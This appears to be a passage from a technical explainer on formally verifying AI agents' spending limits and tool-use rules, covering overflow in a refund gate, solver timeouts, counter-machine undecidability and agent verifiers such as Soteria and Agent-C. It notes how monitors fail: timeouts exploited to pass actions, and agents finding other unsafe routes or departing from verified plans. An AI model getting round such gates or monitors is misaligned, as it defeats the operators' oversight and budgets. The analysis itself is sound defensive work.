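Suppose the refund gate counts in cents and adds with such integers. The budget is 50,000 cents and the limit on one refund is 10,000, so the largest sum the gate computes is 60,000, which fits. Later the shop raises that limit to 20,000. If the agent has spent the whole budget and proposes a refund of 20,000, the true sum is 70,000, but the gate computes 70,000 − 65,536 = 4,464. This is below 50,000, so the gate pays the refund and records a total of 4,464 cents, although the agent has spent 70,000.

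The proof that s + r ≤ 50,000 protects the budget is still valid for whole numbers, but it doesn't apply to the gate, which no longer computes with them.

One remedy is to declare each variable as a bit-vector, a row of 16 binary digits, with addition that wraps around. Each variable then has finitely many possible values, so every such question is decidable, even with multiplication. But solvers usually translate bit-vector operations into large true-or-false formulas, and this becomes slow when the numbers are long or the program multiplies or divides them.

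Another remedy is to keep the mathematical integers and prove separately that no sum goes out of range. For the refund gate, the extra condition is s + r ≤ 65,535, which is linear. A solver would find that this condition fails for s = 50,000 and r = 20,000. The programmer can then rewrite the gate's test as r ≤ 50,000 − s. This subtraction cannot wrap around because the invariant guarantees that s is at most 50,000.

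*SCHWARZ* (Ke, Wu and Li, 2026) combines the two remedies. A language model proposes invariants and intermediate claims for a program, and a fixed checker turns them into formulas for Z3, cvc5 and a third solver. The model chooses between integers and bit-vectors for each claim, and the checker makes sure that the choice respects how the program computes. For one C program, every solver timed out on a final claim written with bit-vectors. The model then proposed an intermediate claim that the relevant operations don't overflow and agree with the same calculation in 64-bit integers. Once the solvers had proved this, they could prove the final claim too.

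The system settled 915 of 1,000 C programs, averaging 1,427 lines, by proving them safe or finding an input that triggers the error. CPAchecker, a conventional verifier that won this category of a 2026 software verification competition, settled 601. Only 13 of the 85 failures were mainly due to the time limit of four hours per program. Ke and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of the failures across all their tests to features that the system could not yet handle properly, such as certain library functions. Describing the program accurately was therefore a bigger obstacle than deciding the resulting formulas. Without a solver, the language model gave the wrong verdict on 17 of the 1,000 programs and called 10 unsafe programs safe.

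### What a timeout has to mean

A timeout leaves open whether a violation exists. The system of Ke and colleagues accepts a program as safe only if the solver returns "unsat" for every formula, and treats "unknown" and timeouts as failed attempts. The solvers usually get 10 to 20 seconds per formula, because many well-chosen steps take milliseconds and a long wait gives the model little information about what went wrong.

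A gate that calls a solver before each action needs the same rule. It should allow the action only if the solver returns "unsat". If it instead blocks the action only when the solver returns "sat", it will allow the action whenever the solver runs out of time. An attacker could then get an action through by making the question too hard to solve in time.

This protects the budget but makes the service worse, because the gate also refuses harmless actions it can't verify in time. In the 2025 competition, Yices2 failed to decide 33 of the 964 formulas that have no solution within 24 seconds. If each formula stood for a harmless action, the gate would wrongly refuse about one in 29. Real gates check much simpler formulas, so the share should normally be far lower. But a customer who can influence the formula, for example by submitting 80 claims for nearly equal amounts, could deliberately keep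 the solver busy and delay everyone else. Limiting the number of claims per request would reduce this risk.

A gate that refuses when its solver times out can still accept a wrong answer. On the formulas without a solution, SMT-COMP gave OpenSMT an error score of 36, while Yices2, SMTInterpol and cvc5 each had 0. Anton left two of Z3's other elimination methods out of his tests because they sometimes led to "unsat" for coin problems that have a solution. A gate that requires "unsat" from two independently written solvers is less likely to accept such an error, but it will refuse more often because either solver can time out.

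The refund gate avoids most of these problems because it doesn't call a solver while it runs. The shop proves the invariant once, before deployment, and the gate then only adds and compares numbers. If the solver times out on the proof, no customer is waiting, and the programmers can try another solver, simplify the rule or supply an intermediate claim. Intermediate claims made a large difference for Ke and colleagues, whose system settled only 756 of the 1,000 C programs without the part that adds them.

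## Counters in loops, where decidability itself can be lost

The verification condition for the refund gate describes one refund, but the shop wants to know that no run of any length breaks the limit. The pessimist and the optimist both assume that properties of counters, budgets and thresholds are Presburger formulas. That is true of a single decision by the gate, which can be written as a formula relating the values before the refund to the values after it. Joining a hundred copies of this formula with "and" describes a hundred refunds in a row, but no fixed number of copies describes runs of every length. Sometimes a single Presburger formula covers every length. For example, m refunds of $5 raise the total by 5m, which is a linear expression that works for every m. Other systems have no such formula, and for some of them no algorithm can decide whether a run ever breaks the limit.

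### Two counters can carry out any computation

A counter machine is a program whose only variables are counters, which hold natural numbers of any size. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or test whether it is zero and choose the next instruction accordingly. A simple linear formula can describe each step.

Loops make such a program much more powerful than its individual steps. To multiply x by y, it needs two more counters, z and w, which start at 0. While x is above 0, it subtracts 1 from x and then runs two inner loops:

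- while y > 0, subtract 1 from y and add 1 to both z and w;
- while w > 0, subtract 1 from w and add 1 to y.

The first inner loop adds y to z, and the second restores y. When x reaches 0, z holds the product of the original x and y. Every step is linear, but no Presburger formula can define multiplication, so none can describe the program's results.

Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that two counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine. The proof starts by cutting the machine's tape in two at the point where the machine is reading and treating each half as a binary number. Writing a digit at the end of a half doubles the number and may add 1, and removing a digit halves it. Loops like the ones above can double and halve a number using a spare counter, so the simulation can be done with three counters.

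The program can replace three counters with two by storing their values a, b and c in one counter as the number 2ᵃ·3ᵇ·5ᶜ. Adding 1 to b multiplies this number by 3, and c is zero exactly when the number is not divisible by 5. For a = 3, b = 1 and c = 0, the number is 24, and adding 1 to b makes it 72. The program uses the other counter as the spare for multiplying and dividing.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops. It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every program with two counters, whether it ever reaches a given instruction, such as one that overspends a budget. This weakens the optimistic argument, which relied on Presburger's algorithm to settle every question about counters.

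### A budget that may or may not run out

The difficulty can appear in a very short program. In the following one, c is a budget that starts at 0 and h is a number that starts at 8. The program repeats two steps:

- if h is even, add 2 to c, and if h is odd, subtract 1 from c;
- add half of h to h, rounding the half down.

Both steps are Presburger formulas. The values of h begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, and those of c begin 0, 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9. Does c ever fall to −1?

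Nobody knows whether the budget ever runs out. The program is a rewritten six-state Turing machine. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reports that simulations have reached 2³⁸ steps (about 275 billion), by which point c is above 2³⁷. If odd and even values of h were as unpredictable as coin tosses, the chance of c ever returning to −1 from there would be about 1 in 10 to the power 28.7 billion. This is overwhelming evidence that the budget never runs out, but it isn't a proof, because h follows a fixed rule. A proof would require knowing how the powers of 3/2 behave, a long-standing open problem in number theory.

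In *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, Brubaker compares the program to the Collatz conjecture, which is about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd n with 3n + 1. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, mathematicians have to determine whether the program halts before they can find the sixth "busy beaver" number, a measure of how long six-state machines can run before stopping. The number was still unknown in November 2026.

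An open problem about one program is weaker than Minsky's theorem, because the problem may yet be solved. But it does show that a verifier can fail to reach an answer on a loop of two linear steps, even without an elaborate encoding of a Turing machine.

The refund agent avoids this because its counters have limits. With the correct gate, only 2,973 combinations of s and n can occur, so a program could check them all. This becomes infeasible with many counters. If 1,000 customers each had a separate budget and refund count, the number of combinations would have more than 3,400 digits.

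### Counters without a test for zero

Removing the zero test is one way to make the general problem decidable. In a vector addition system, each transition adds a fixed list of numbers to the counters and can occur whenever no counter would fall below zero. Petri nets describe the same systems as tokens that move between places, and engineers use them to model workflows and communication protocols.

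The refund agent fits this model if its counters record what is left. Let b = 500 − s be the remaining budget and m = 8 − n the number of refunds still available. The agent starts at (500, 8), and a refund of r dollars adds (−r, −1). The gate's limits on s and n become the rule that no counter may fall below zero. A top-up of $50 would be another transition, (50, 0). The model can't express a rule that applies only when an unlimited counter is exactly zero, such as "start a new batch only when no claims are pending".

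The reachability problem is to decide whether a system can get from one given set of values to another. Ernst Mayr found an algorithm in 1981, but for decades nobody knew how long solving the problem takes in the worst case. Jérôme Leroux and Sylvain Schmitz proved an upper bound in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019). Czerwiński and Orlikowski proved a matching lower bound in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021), as did Leroux independently.

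The limit comes from a sequence of functions. The first is F₁(n) = 2n, and each later one applies the previous function n times, starting from 1, so F₂(n) = 2ⁿ and F₃(n) is a tower of n twos. The Ackermann function at n is Fₙ(n), which equals 2, 4 and 16 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and a tower of 65,536 twos for n = 4. Deciding a Presburger sentence takes at most triply exponential time, which grows far more slowly.

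The lower-bound proof shows how a system without zero tests can perform them indirectly. If a counter c never exceeds a limit M, the system can keep a second counter equal to M − c. Then c is zero exactly when the second counter has reached M. For a small M, the system can check this by subtracting M from the second counter in one transition, which is possible only if that counter has reached M, and adding M back in the next. The proof needs values of M far too large to write into a transition, so Czerwiński and Orlikowski use two further counters, y and z, that start with z = M·y.

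For each test, the system subtracts 2 from y. It then moves units from the second counter to c and back, subtracting 1 from z for each unit moved. Each direction allows at most M moves, and the total is 2M only if c was zero before and after the test. A false test therefore subtracts too little from z, and no later test can make up the difference. So if y and z are both zero at the end of the run, every test was genuine. The rest of the proof builds small systems that can produce the starting values for an enormous M.

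These results concern exact values, and budget questions are usually easier. To check whether spending can exceed $500, we only need to know whether a counter can reach 501 or more, and the other counters can hold any values. *Linear arithmetic theories* (Haase, 2021) lists this "coverability" problem as EXPSPACE-complete, which means it can require memory exponential in the size of the system, but no more.

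The number of counters also matters. Chen, Fu and Fu (2026), in *Reachability in Five-Dimensional Vector Addition Systems Is PSPACE-Complete*, summarise the known results for systems that also have a finite set of states restricting which transitions are available. Reachability in these systems is NP-complete with one counter and PSPACE-complete with two, so polynomial memory is enough in both cases. Exponential memory is enough for three counters. With nine or more, the memory needed is known to grow at least as fast as a tower of exponentials. Chen and colleagues proved that without such states, reachability with five counters is still only PSPACE-complete.

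The shared premise still holds for small systems. If a system has states and up to two counters, or no states and up to five counters, a Presburger formula can always define the set of values reachable from a given start. This can fail with three counters and states, or with six counters and no states. The refund agent has two counters and no additional states, so it is well within these limits.

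For larger systems, a verifier can try an approximation that Haase describes, in which counters may fall below zero during a run. A Presburger formula can define the values reachable this way, which include every value the real system can reach. If none of them breaks the limit, the real system is safe, but a violation may be a false alarm because the real system may never reach that value.

### Budgets that only go down

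When the refund agent's total can only rise, a run that ends at $500 or less was never above $500. The order of the refunds doesn't matter, so we only need to know how often each action can occur. Rohit Parikh proved in the 1960s that, for any context-free grammar, the possible combinations of counts in the sequences it generates form a semilinear set, which a Presburger formula can define. Such grammars can describe the runs of programs with nested procedure calls.

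For an ordinary flowchart, the formula follows from Euler's solution to the problem of the bridges of Königsberg. Suppose an agent starts and ends its day at a help desk, where it can hand out $8 gift cards or open a review for a fee of $3. During a review it can hand out $5 gift cards, and then it returns to the desk. Write a for the number of $8 cards, b for the number of reviews opened, c for the number of $5 cards and d for the number of returns to the desk. The agent can spend exactly s dollars when there exist a, b, c, d ≥ 0 with

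b = d, (c = 0 or b ≥ 1) and s = 8a + 3b + 5c.

The equation b = d means that the agent leaves the desk as often as it returns. The condition in brackets rules out $5 cards handed out in a review that never began. Without it, the formula would allow a total of $5, which no real run can produce.

In a larger flowchart, the formula must require every visited state to be connected to the start. Chistikov and Haase describe the standard method, which numbers the visited states by distance from the start and requires each one to be reached from a neighbour with a smaller number. The formula's length is proportional to the flowchart's size, and its only quantifiers are "there exists".

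Oscar Ibarra extended this idea in 1978 to counters that can change direction. Demri (2010) defines a reversal in *On Selective Unboundedness of VASS* as a switch between a period in which a counter never falls and one in which it never rises. Ibarra proved that if each counter has a fixed limit on its number of reversals, an algorithm can compute a Presburger formula for the reachable values, even when the program tests for zero.

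This is because such a run has a limited number of phases, and within each phase every counter moves in only one direction. A counter can therefore switch between zero and positive at most once per phase, and splitting the phase at that point fixes the result of every zero test in each part. The formula can then count the actions in each part separately. According to *Ramsey Quantifiers in Linear Arithmetics* (2023), this takes polynomial time and gives an existential formula, even if one counter may reverse without limit.

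Verification is therefore decidable for a budget that the agent only spends. It is also decidable for a budget with monthly top-ups over a year, because each top-up adds at most two reversals, and even for a single budget with unlimited top-ups, as long as all the other counters have a limit on reversals. This guarantee does not extend to two budgets with unlimited top-ups. If the rules also test whether each budget is exactly empty, the two budgets can act as Minsky's two counters, and no algorithm can handle all such systems.

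Demri recalls that it is undecidable whether a program with zero tests has a limit on reversals, and proves that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete for programs without zero tests. A designer can avoid this problem by having the gate count the top-ups and refuse any after the twelfth.

Programs whose loops are not nested are also manageable, provided each loop adds fixed amounts to the counters. After m repetitions, each counter has changed by m times a fixed number, which is a linear expression. Because the change is steady, the formula only has to check the first and last repetitions to ensure no counter falls below zero. Chen and colleagues call a sequence of fixed paths and such loops a linear path scheme.

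The multiplication program falls outside this case because its outer loop contains inner loops whose number of repetitions depends on y. The program with the unsettled budget has only one loop, but it increases h by about half each time instead of by a fixed amount.

*Bounded Underapproximations* (2008) gives a more general condition. If a computable Presburger formula describes the effect of repeating each loop any number of times, quantifier elimination gives the reachable values. But no algorithm can tell for every loop whether such a formula exists. Soteria, the agent system of He and colleagues, avoids loops by rejecting plans that contain a cycle.

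### One step instead of every run

With an invariant such as s ≤ 500, we don't need to describe the reachable values. If the start, the steps and the invariant are all Presburger formulas, an algorithm can decide whether the invariant holds at the start, whether it is inductive (preserved by every step) and whether it rules out a violation. Minsky's theorem doesn't prevent this, because each check involves at most one step of the program.

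A true property can fail to be inductive. Suppose the gate checks each refund r against a separate balance b, which starts at 500, instead of against the total s. It allows the refund only if 0 < r ≤ b, then subtracts r from b and adds it to s. Spending still never exceeds $500, but s ≤ 500 is no longer inductive. From s = 500 and b = 100, the gate would allow a refund of $100 and the total would rise to $600.

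No run reaches that state, because the money spent and the money left would have to add up to $600. The condition s ≤ 500 doesn't exclude it, since it says nothing about b. A stronger invariant does:

s + b = 500 and b ≥ 0.

It holds at the start, where s = 0 and b = 500. A refund turns s + b into (s + r) + (b − r), which is the same number, and b − r is not negative because the gate required r ≤ b. Since b is at least 0, s is at most 500, which is what the shop wanted to prove.

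This also works for budgets that can rise and fall any number of times. Let T be the total the shop has authorised. A top-up adds the same amount to b and T, and a cancelled refund moves money from s back to b. The invariant becomes s + b = T and b ≥ 0, and each of these steps preserves it. A shop with ten such budgets can prove ten invariants of this form. Nobody has an algorithm that handles all systems with several budgets and unlimited top-ups, but these particular systems can be proved correct in a few lines.

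A gate can make even the unsettled budget safe. If the gate blocks the subtraction whenever c is 0, then c ≥ 0 is an inductive invariant, and the proof no longer depends on h. It is still unknown whether the gate is useful, that is, whether it ever has to block a subtraction. Answering that is exactly as hard as the original problem.

Someone has to find the invariant, and some safe programs have no Presburger invariant that proves them safe. Suppose every safe counter machine had one. An algorithm could then generate every Presburger formula and check each one, while also searching longer and longer runs for a violation. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the algorithm would decide safety for every counter machine, which contradicts Minsky's theorem.

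When someone designs a gate to respect a budget, the invariant is usually close to the designer's reason for expecting the gate to work. If the invariant isn't obvious, a language model can propose candidates and a solver can check them, as in the system of Ke and colleagues.

### Checking runs up to a chosen length

Without an invariant, a verifier can still check all runs up to some length K, which is called bounded model checking. It joins K copies of the formula for one step, starting from the actual initial values, and has a solver look for a violation at any point. The combined formula has no quantifier alternation, and its length is proportional to K.

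If K is too small, the solver can miss a bug, as it does with the refund gate that tests s ≤ 500 instead of s + r ≤ 500. Five refunds of at most $100 can't exceed $500, so the solver returns "unsat" for K = 5, but it finds a violation for K = 6. For the correct gate, K = 8 covers every run, because the gate never allows a ninth refund and blocked proposals change nothing. A limit on one counter can therefore make a bounded check a complete proof.

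*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies bounded checking to agents. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load, with a list of the capabilities the skill may use, such as reading files or contacting a website. Metere combines three methods. The first analyses the scripts to find every capability they could use. The second makes the software running the agent reject calls to unlisted capabilities. The third, bounded checking, looks for a session in which something in the outside world changes without a matching approved call in the log.

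The suggested limit for this check is about 100 calls, because the software holds calls in a buffer of roughly that length and compares the log with the actual effects each time it empties the buffer. For an example skill that summarises web pages, Z3 returned "unsat" for K = 100. Metere reports that this step took a few seconds per skill.

By default, the published code goes through the possible sequences of calls one by one instead of using a solver. It counts all capabilities outside the list as one extra option, so ten capabilities and eight calls give 11⁸ sequences, or about 214 million, which Metere considers small enough to enumerate. The web-page skill has three capabilities after a correction to its list. At the example's length of 100 calls, it would have 4¹⁰⁰ sequences, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, so checking it needs a solver.

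An "unsat" result for K = 100 does not cover sessions longer than 100 calls. For longer sessions, Metere relies on comparing the log with the effects while the agent runs, which does not prove safety in advance. The guarantee also assumes that the software running the agent is correct. Metere treats the language model as an adversary that might propose anything, so the guarantee does not cover how the model behaves. An agent can still reveal sensitive information in an ordinary message, and someone can still trick or force a person into approving a harmful call.

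Metere's property concerns which capabilities an agent uses, not how much it spends. A skill with permission to make payments could make a thousand without leaving its list, and Metere names unbounded consumption among the risks the methods do not remove. A shop could check a budget the same way by adding the running total to the formula, but 100 calls may be too few to reach an overspend. Suppose each refund is at most $4, the number of refunds is unlimited, and the gate again tests s ≤ 500. The first overspend can't happen before the 126th refund, so a check with K = 100 misses the error. Trying to prove that s ≤ 500 is inductive finds the error in a single step, because the proof has to consider every total the invariant allows, including $500.

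## Proving an agent's plan before it acts

A bounded check must cover every sequence of calls that the language model might propose. If the agent first writes a plan for one task, the verifier only has to consider the few courses of action in that plan. Soteria, which He and colleagues published in November 2026, turns each such plan into verification conditions and has a solver check them before the agent calls any tool.

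When Dantas and colleagues searched the literature in May 2026, they found no system that gave formal safety guarantees for an agent's whole task. They also cite a study that gives a reason to look beyond single actions. A monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes.

### A plan with guards

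Soteria needs a contract for each tool and a set of rules for the whole run. A contract has a precondition, which the tool's inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition, which its result will satisfy. For example, a payment tool's contract may require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. A rule can connect several calls, as in "look up the reservation before cancelling it". People prepare the contracts and rules once for each kind of work, with a language model's help, and Soteria reuses them for every task.

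The agent's language model then writes a plan as a graph in which each point is a stage of the task. Each arrow includes at most one tool call and may have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far.

Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation. In the example of He and colleagues, the airline allows this only within 24 hours of booking, and the agent must first verify that the customer hasn't already taken any of the flights. The model proposes this plan:

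1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate h, the number of hours since the booking.
3. If h ≤ 24, go to step 4. Otherwise, refuse and stop.
4. Cancel the reservation and stop.

The plan respects the time limit but forgets to check whether the customer has already flown.

### Three checks on the cancellation

Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that sends formulas to Z3. For each stage, it determines what must be true whenever the agent reaches that stage. A tool call adds the tool's postcondition to these facts, and a guard adds its condition. Where two paths meet, the facts from at least one of them must hold.

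Soteria first checks that every call meets the tool's precondition. If cancelling requires a valid reservation ID, for instance, the verification condition is:

if everything known at step 4 is true, then the reservation ID is valid.

The plan starts with a valid ID and never changes it, so this holds.

It then checks that the plan can't get stuck. Step 3 offers two ways to continue, so the condition is:

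for every h that the time tool can return, h ≤ 24 or h > 24.

This is true too, so the plan does not get stuck. If the model had written the guards as h < 24 and h > 24, the solver would have found that the plan gets stuck at h = 24. Checking whether the refund agent can get stuck required a "there exists", because that agent could choose any amount. A plan lists its options, so the formula can join them with "or" and has no quantifier alternation. Soteria also checks for stages that the agent can never reach.

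Checking the rules takes more preparation. Soteria adds records to the proof that don't exist when the agent runs. They include a log for each tool that a rule mentions, with the number, inputs and result of every call. At the end of every path through the plan, the logs must satisfy each rule. The rule about flown flights becomes:

for every cancellation c in the log, there exists a flight check f with a smaller number than c, the same reservation ID, and the result "no flights flown".

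The proposed plan makes one cancellation and no flight checks, so no such f exists. Dafny reports an error, and Soteria reports to the model which rule the plan breaks. The model can fix the plan by adding a flight check after step 1 and continuing only if no flights have been flown. Adding the check but ignoring its result would not be enough, because the proof must cover every result the tool might return.

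The model gets up to eight retries. If no version passes every check, Soteria uses the one with the most proven rules and warns the agent about the rules it couldn't prove.

### The logic behind the rules

Of the 98 rules that He and colleagues wrote for their tests, only 13 compare amounts, counts or lengths of text. One limits a booking to three gift cards, for example, and another sets compensation at $50 or $100 times the number of passengers. All 13 are linear constraints, and most involve only one or two quantities.

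None of the rules adds up amounts from several calls. Under the gift card rule, a payment must not exceed the balance shown by some earlier lookup. If one lookup shows $300, two bookings could each charge $200 to the same card without breaking the rule, and the booking tool would have to refuse the second. The experiments therefore don't test budgets like the refund agent's, although a rule about a running total would still be linear.

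The quantifiers go beyond plain Presburger arithmetic. Its variables stand for numbers, but the rule about flown flights refers to positions in a log and what the log contains there. Joseph Halpern proved in 1991 that Presburger arithmetic becomes undecidable, and far harder than ordinary undecidable problems, if formulas may refer to even one unspecified set of numbers. Presburger's algorithm is therefore not guaranteed to decide statements about arbitrary logs.

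Soteria's plans avoid most of this difficulty because they can't contain cycles. A plan with a single cancellation step can cancel at most once, so "for every cancellation" covers at most one case. A verifier can replace such quantifiers with a short list of alternatives. In the corrected plan, the flight check is the second call and the cancellation is the fourth, so "a smaller number" means 2 < 4. Most of the remaining conditions compare numbers, IDs and text. Some quantifiers are left, because a rule can refer to every payment in a list of unknown length, and a plan can apply an action to every item in a list.

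*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) allows loops in a plan but doesn't track numbers. It extends CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against instructions hidden in an agent's data. CaMeLoT translates each plan into a system with finitely many states, which record only true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent has called a certain tool. A program called a model checker then explores all the states to look for violations. The translation assumes that a loop may stop after any number of rounds, so the checker can reject a safe plan but doesn't miss violations inside loops. The method could check 22 of 28 security policies from CaMeL. The other six depend on facts that are unknown until the agent runs, such as who can read a shared file.

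Soteria's proofs also assume that the contracts are true. If the time tool returned days instead of hours, a reservation made 20 days ago would satisfy h ≤ 24 and the agent would cancel it. Soteria checks each result against the tool's postcondition and stops the run if the result violates it. This check wouldn't catch the wrong unit if the postcondition only required h to be a nonnegative number. It also happens after the tool has run, which is too late to prevent any change the tool made.

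### What the proof contributed

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks, and 43 longer tasks from Toolathlon involving files and documents. They used four language models and gave the verifier at most 10 seconds for each stage of a plan. Soteria had no rule violations with any of the models, while every other method they tested had some on every benchmark.

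Soteria also completed more tasks without a violation. With Claude Opus 4.6, it did this on 88.0% of the airline tasks and 90.4% of the retail tasks, compared with 56.0% and 46.5% for the best alternatives. Toolathlon was much harder, and Soteria completed 9.3% to 18.6% of the tasks, depending on the model.

Reusable sub-plans made verification succeed more often. A sub-plan handles a standard procedure, such as a cancellation, and Soteria has already verified it. A larger plan can call it like a tool, and the larger plan's proof relies only on the sub-plan's contract. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 planning rounds ended with a fully verified plan with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them. Without sub-plans, the model often kept breaking rules, and fixing this would have required redesigning the plan. The failures that remained with sub-plans were syntax errors.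 The main difficulty was getting the model to write a correct plan, and He and colleagues do not mention any plan that failed because the arithmetic took too long.

The system was tested on the 50 airline tasks with its parts added one at a time, to measure what each contributed. In the table, "success" means completing a task without a violation.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
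|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With proof | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With proof and sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With proof, sub-plans and runtime monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

The proof removed three violations for each model, and the monitor removed all those that remained. The proof had such a small effect because it covers only the plan, and the language model can depart from the plan when carrying it out. Some plans were also only partly verified. With GPT-5.4-mini and sub-plans, the proof succeeded in 65 of 68 rounds, so departures from the plan probably caused most of the 12 violations that remained after the proof.

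The monitor checks each call at runtime. It adds the proposed call to the log of actual calls and goes through the log entry by entry to see whether the call would break a rule, which doesn't require a solver. It enforces the same rules that He and colleagues used to count violations, so the absence of violations is largely a consequence of the design.

The experiment doesn't show how much the proof adds to a monitor, because no version combined the monitor with unverified plans. It also didn't test rules that require a later action, where a proof should help most because a monitor can block a forbidden call but can't make the agent carry out a required one. Two of the 98 rules are of this kind. Both are in Toolathlon and require the agent to read a file again after writing or editing it. All the airline rules are about what must happen before a call.

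A good plan can help even when the agent wouldn't break any rules. On one retail task without Soteria, Opus 4.6 made 11 calls to gather everything it needed for an exchange, then transferred the customer to a human. With Soteria, the same model completed the exchange. The size of this benefit is less certain than the headline figures suggest. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec, a monitor without plans, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria again had no violations in any run, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4.

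Soteria has a stricter mode in which the agent can take only the steps in a fully verified plan. In this mode the proof is enough to keep the agent within the rules, as long as the contracts are true, and the monitor isn't needed. But the agent is less flexible: if the customer also asks about a second reservation, the strict mode blocks the harmless lookup because the plan doesn't include it.

### Asking the solver before each call

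*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which uses a solver without requiring a plan. Whenever the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the log and uses Z3 to check whether the run could still continue in a way that satisfies every rule. Suppose the agent must close every file it opens. Agent-C lets it open a file, since it can close the file later, but doesn't let it finish normally while the file is open.

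Here "sat" means the call is acceptable, because Z3 is searching for a permitted continuation rather than a violation. Agent-C rejects the call if Z3 returns anything else, so a timeout can't let a forbidden call through.

These formulas are harder in principle than those about Soteria's plans, because they have quantifiers over a future of unlimited length. The rule language also lets users multiply variables, so no algorithm can decide every rule they might write. Kamath and colleagues' example rules are much simpler and mostly compare IDs or payment methods. On retail and airline tasks, Agent-C prevented all violations for the five models they tested. Without Agent-C, GPT-5 followed the policy in about 71% of the ordinary airline tasks.

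### How long the checks take

Published times rarely show how long the solver itself takes. In the airline tests of He and colleagues, the median planning time per conversation turn was between 0.4 and 2.7 seconds, depending on the model, and 99% of turns took less than 8 seconds. They do not report the solver's share. Planning again at every turn also raised the average cost of an airline task with GPT-5.4-mini from about 3 cents to 12.5 cents.

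Agent-C allows Z3 up to two minutes per query. Ordinary tasks with the model Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C's restrictions and 333 seconds without them. The difference includes the time the model spends replacing rejected calls, so it doesn't measure the solver's time alone.

Other papers report short times for different kinds of checks. *Agentproof* (2026) looks for dead ends and steps in the wrong order in the workflow graphs that developers write for agents. It takes less than a second even for graphs with 5,000 nodes. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) describes a robot planner that accepts or rejects a plan with several steps in about three seconds. It checks the steps in parallel, so the total time depends on the slowest one. Logical reasoning takes up about 99% of the time per step, so a more complicated set of rules could slow it down noticeably.

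Quantifiers over logs are more likely to cause delays than arithmetic. The closest published evidence concerns arrays, which are lists whose entries a formula can look up by position. In *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026), Z3 solved 141 formulas about arrays and cvc5 solved 321, out of 1,015 (a total inferred from the published averages). Both took about 0.8 seconds on average when they succeeded, but often ran to the limit of 1,200 seconds when they didn't. With suggestions from a language model, Z3 solved 701. These formulas come from a solver benchmark, not from agents' plans, whose logs are usually short. But they show that an unrestricted quantifier over a list can keep a solver from finishing within the time limit.

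Some useful checks don't need a solver. When Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn written policies into rules for a gate, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that also blocked the two tools for authenticating the user, so no conversation could get past it. Their compiler finds such errors by comparing each rule with a description of the available tools. It repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail rules using simple checks like this one.

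### A spending cap on every branch

Soteria's rules contain no spending total, but other systems send budgets to a solver. *FormalJudge* (2026) uses Dafny and Z3 to judge an agent's work. A language model extracts the total cost and the limit, and the solver checks that the cost does not exceed the limit. Both numbers are already known, so this is a runtime check that ordinary code could do just as well.

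ClauZ3, a small experimental tool, proves that an agent's program will stay within a spending limit even when the amounts aren't yet known. The agent writes a short Python program and states guarantees about what it will do, such as "spend at most $500". Z3 checks the guarantees on every branch of the program, and the user then approves them without having to read the code. The program runs only after both steps.

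In the documentation's main example, a user asks the agent to pay a card bill but spend no more than $500. The agent's program looks up the balance b and pays the smaller of b and 500. If p is the payment, a violation would have to satisfy

p > 500, and either (b ≤ 500 and p = b) or (b > 500 and p = 500).

Both alternatives contradict p > 500, so the program stays within the limit whatever the balance is. The formula has two variables and no quantifier alternation, and it resembles the one for the refund gate. The documentation gives no solver times, but Z3 should solve a formula like this quickly.

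For programs that make several payments, ClauZ3 records the conditions under which the program reaches each one and can add up the amounts. It handles a loop with a fixed number of rounds by writing out each round, so five payments of at most $100 each become five separate amounts with a total of at most $500. It rejects every program that contains a "while" loop, even when the loop is certain to stop and the guarantee is true. It also assumes that the declared effects of the functions that move money are accurate. If a payment function added an undeclared fee, the proof would not include it.

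The guarantee covers one run of one program. If the agent submits a second program with the same guarantee and the user approves it, the two together can spend $1,000. Limiting the combined total requires a record of spending that persists after each program ends.

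## Spending limits, and when a simple counter is enough

A gate that keeps its own running total s can check a proposed refund r against the budget with an addition and a comparison. Sajjad Khan, who compiled the catalogue of overspending incidents in *Token Budgets*, also built a budget library that does this kind of arithmetic. Each of its operations took about a nanosecond, whereas a call to a language model usually takes seconds.

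A gate can be fast and still apply the wrong test, so the one-line proof of the invariant is still worth having. A proof can also help when the agent has several payments to make. Suppose the limit is $500, the total so far is $350, and the agent has promised a customer three refunds of $60. The gate allows the first two, which bring the total to $470, and blocks the third. Each decision is correct, but the agent has broken its promise. A verifier with the whole plan would have found before the first payment that the three refunds would bring the total to $530. He et al., whose runtime monitor also checks the actual values in each call, call this advantage of a verified plan "global foresight". The agent can also use the plan to find another way to finish the task after the monitor blocks a call.

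The one-line proof assumes that every payment goes through the gate, that nothing changes the total between the test and the payment, and that r is the amount the shop will really pay. If any of these assumptions is false, spending can exceed the budget.

### Sixty-three overruns

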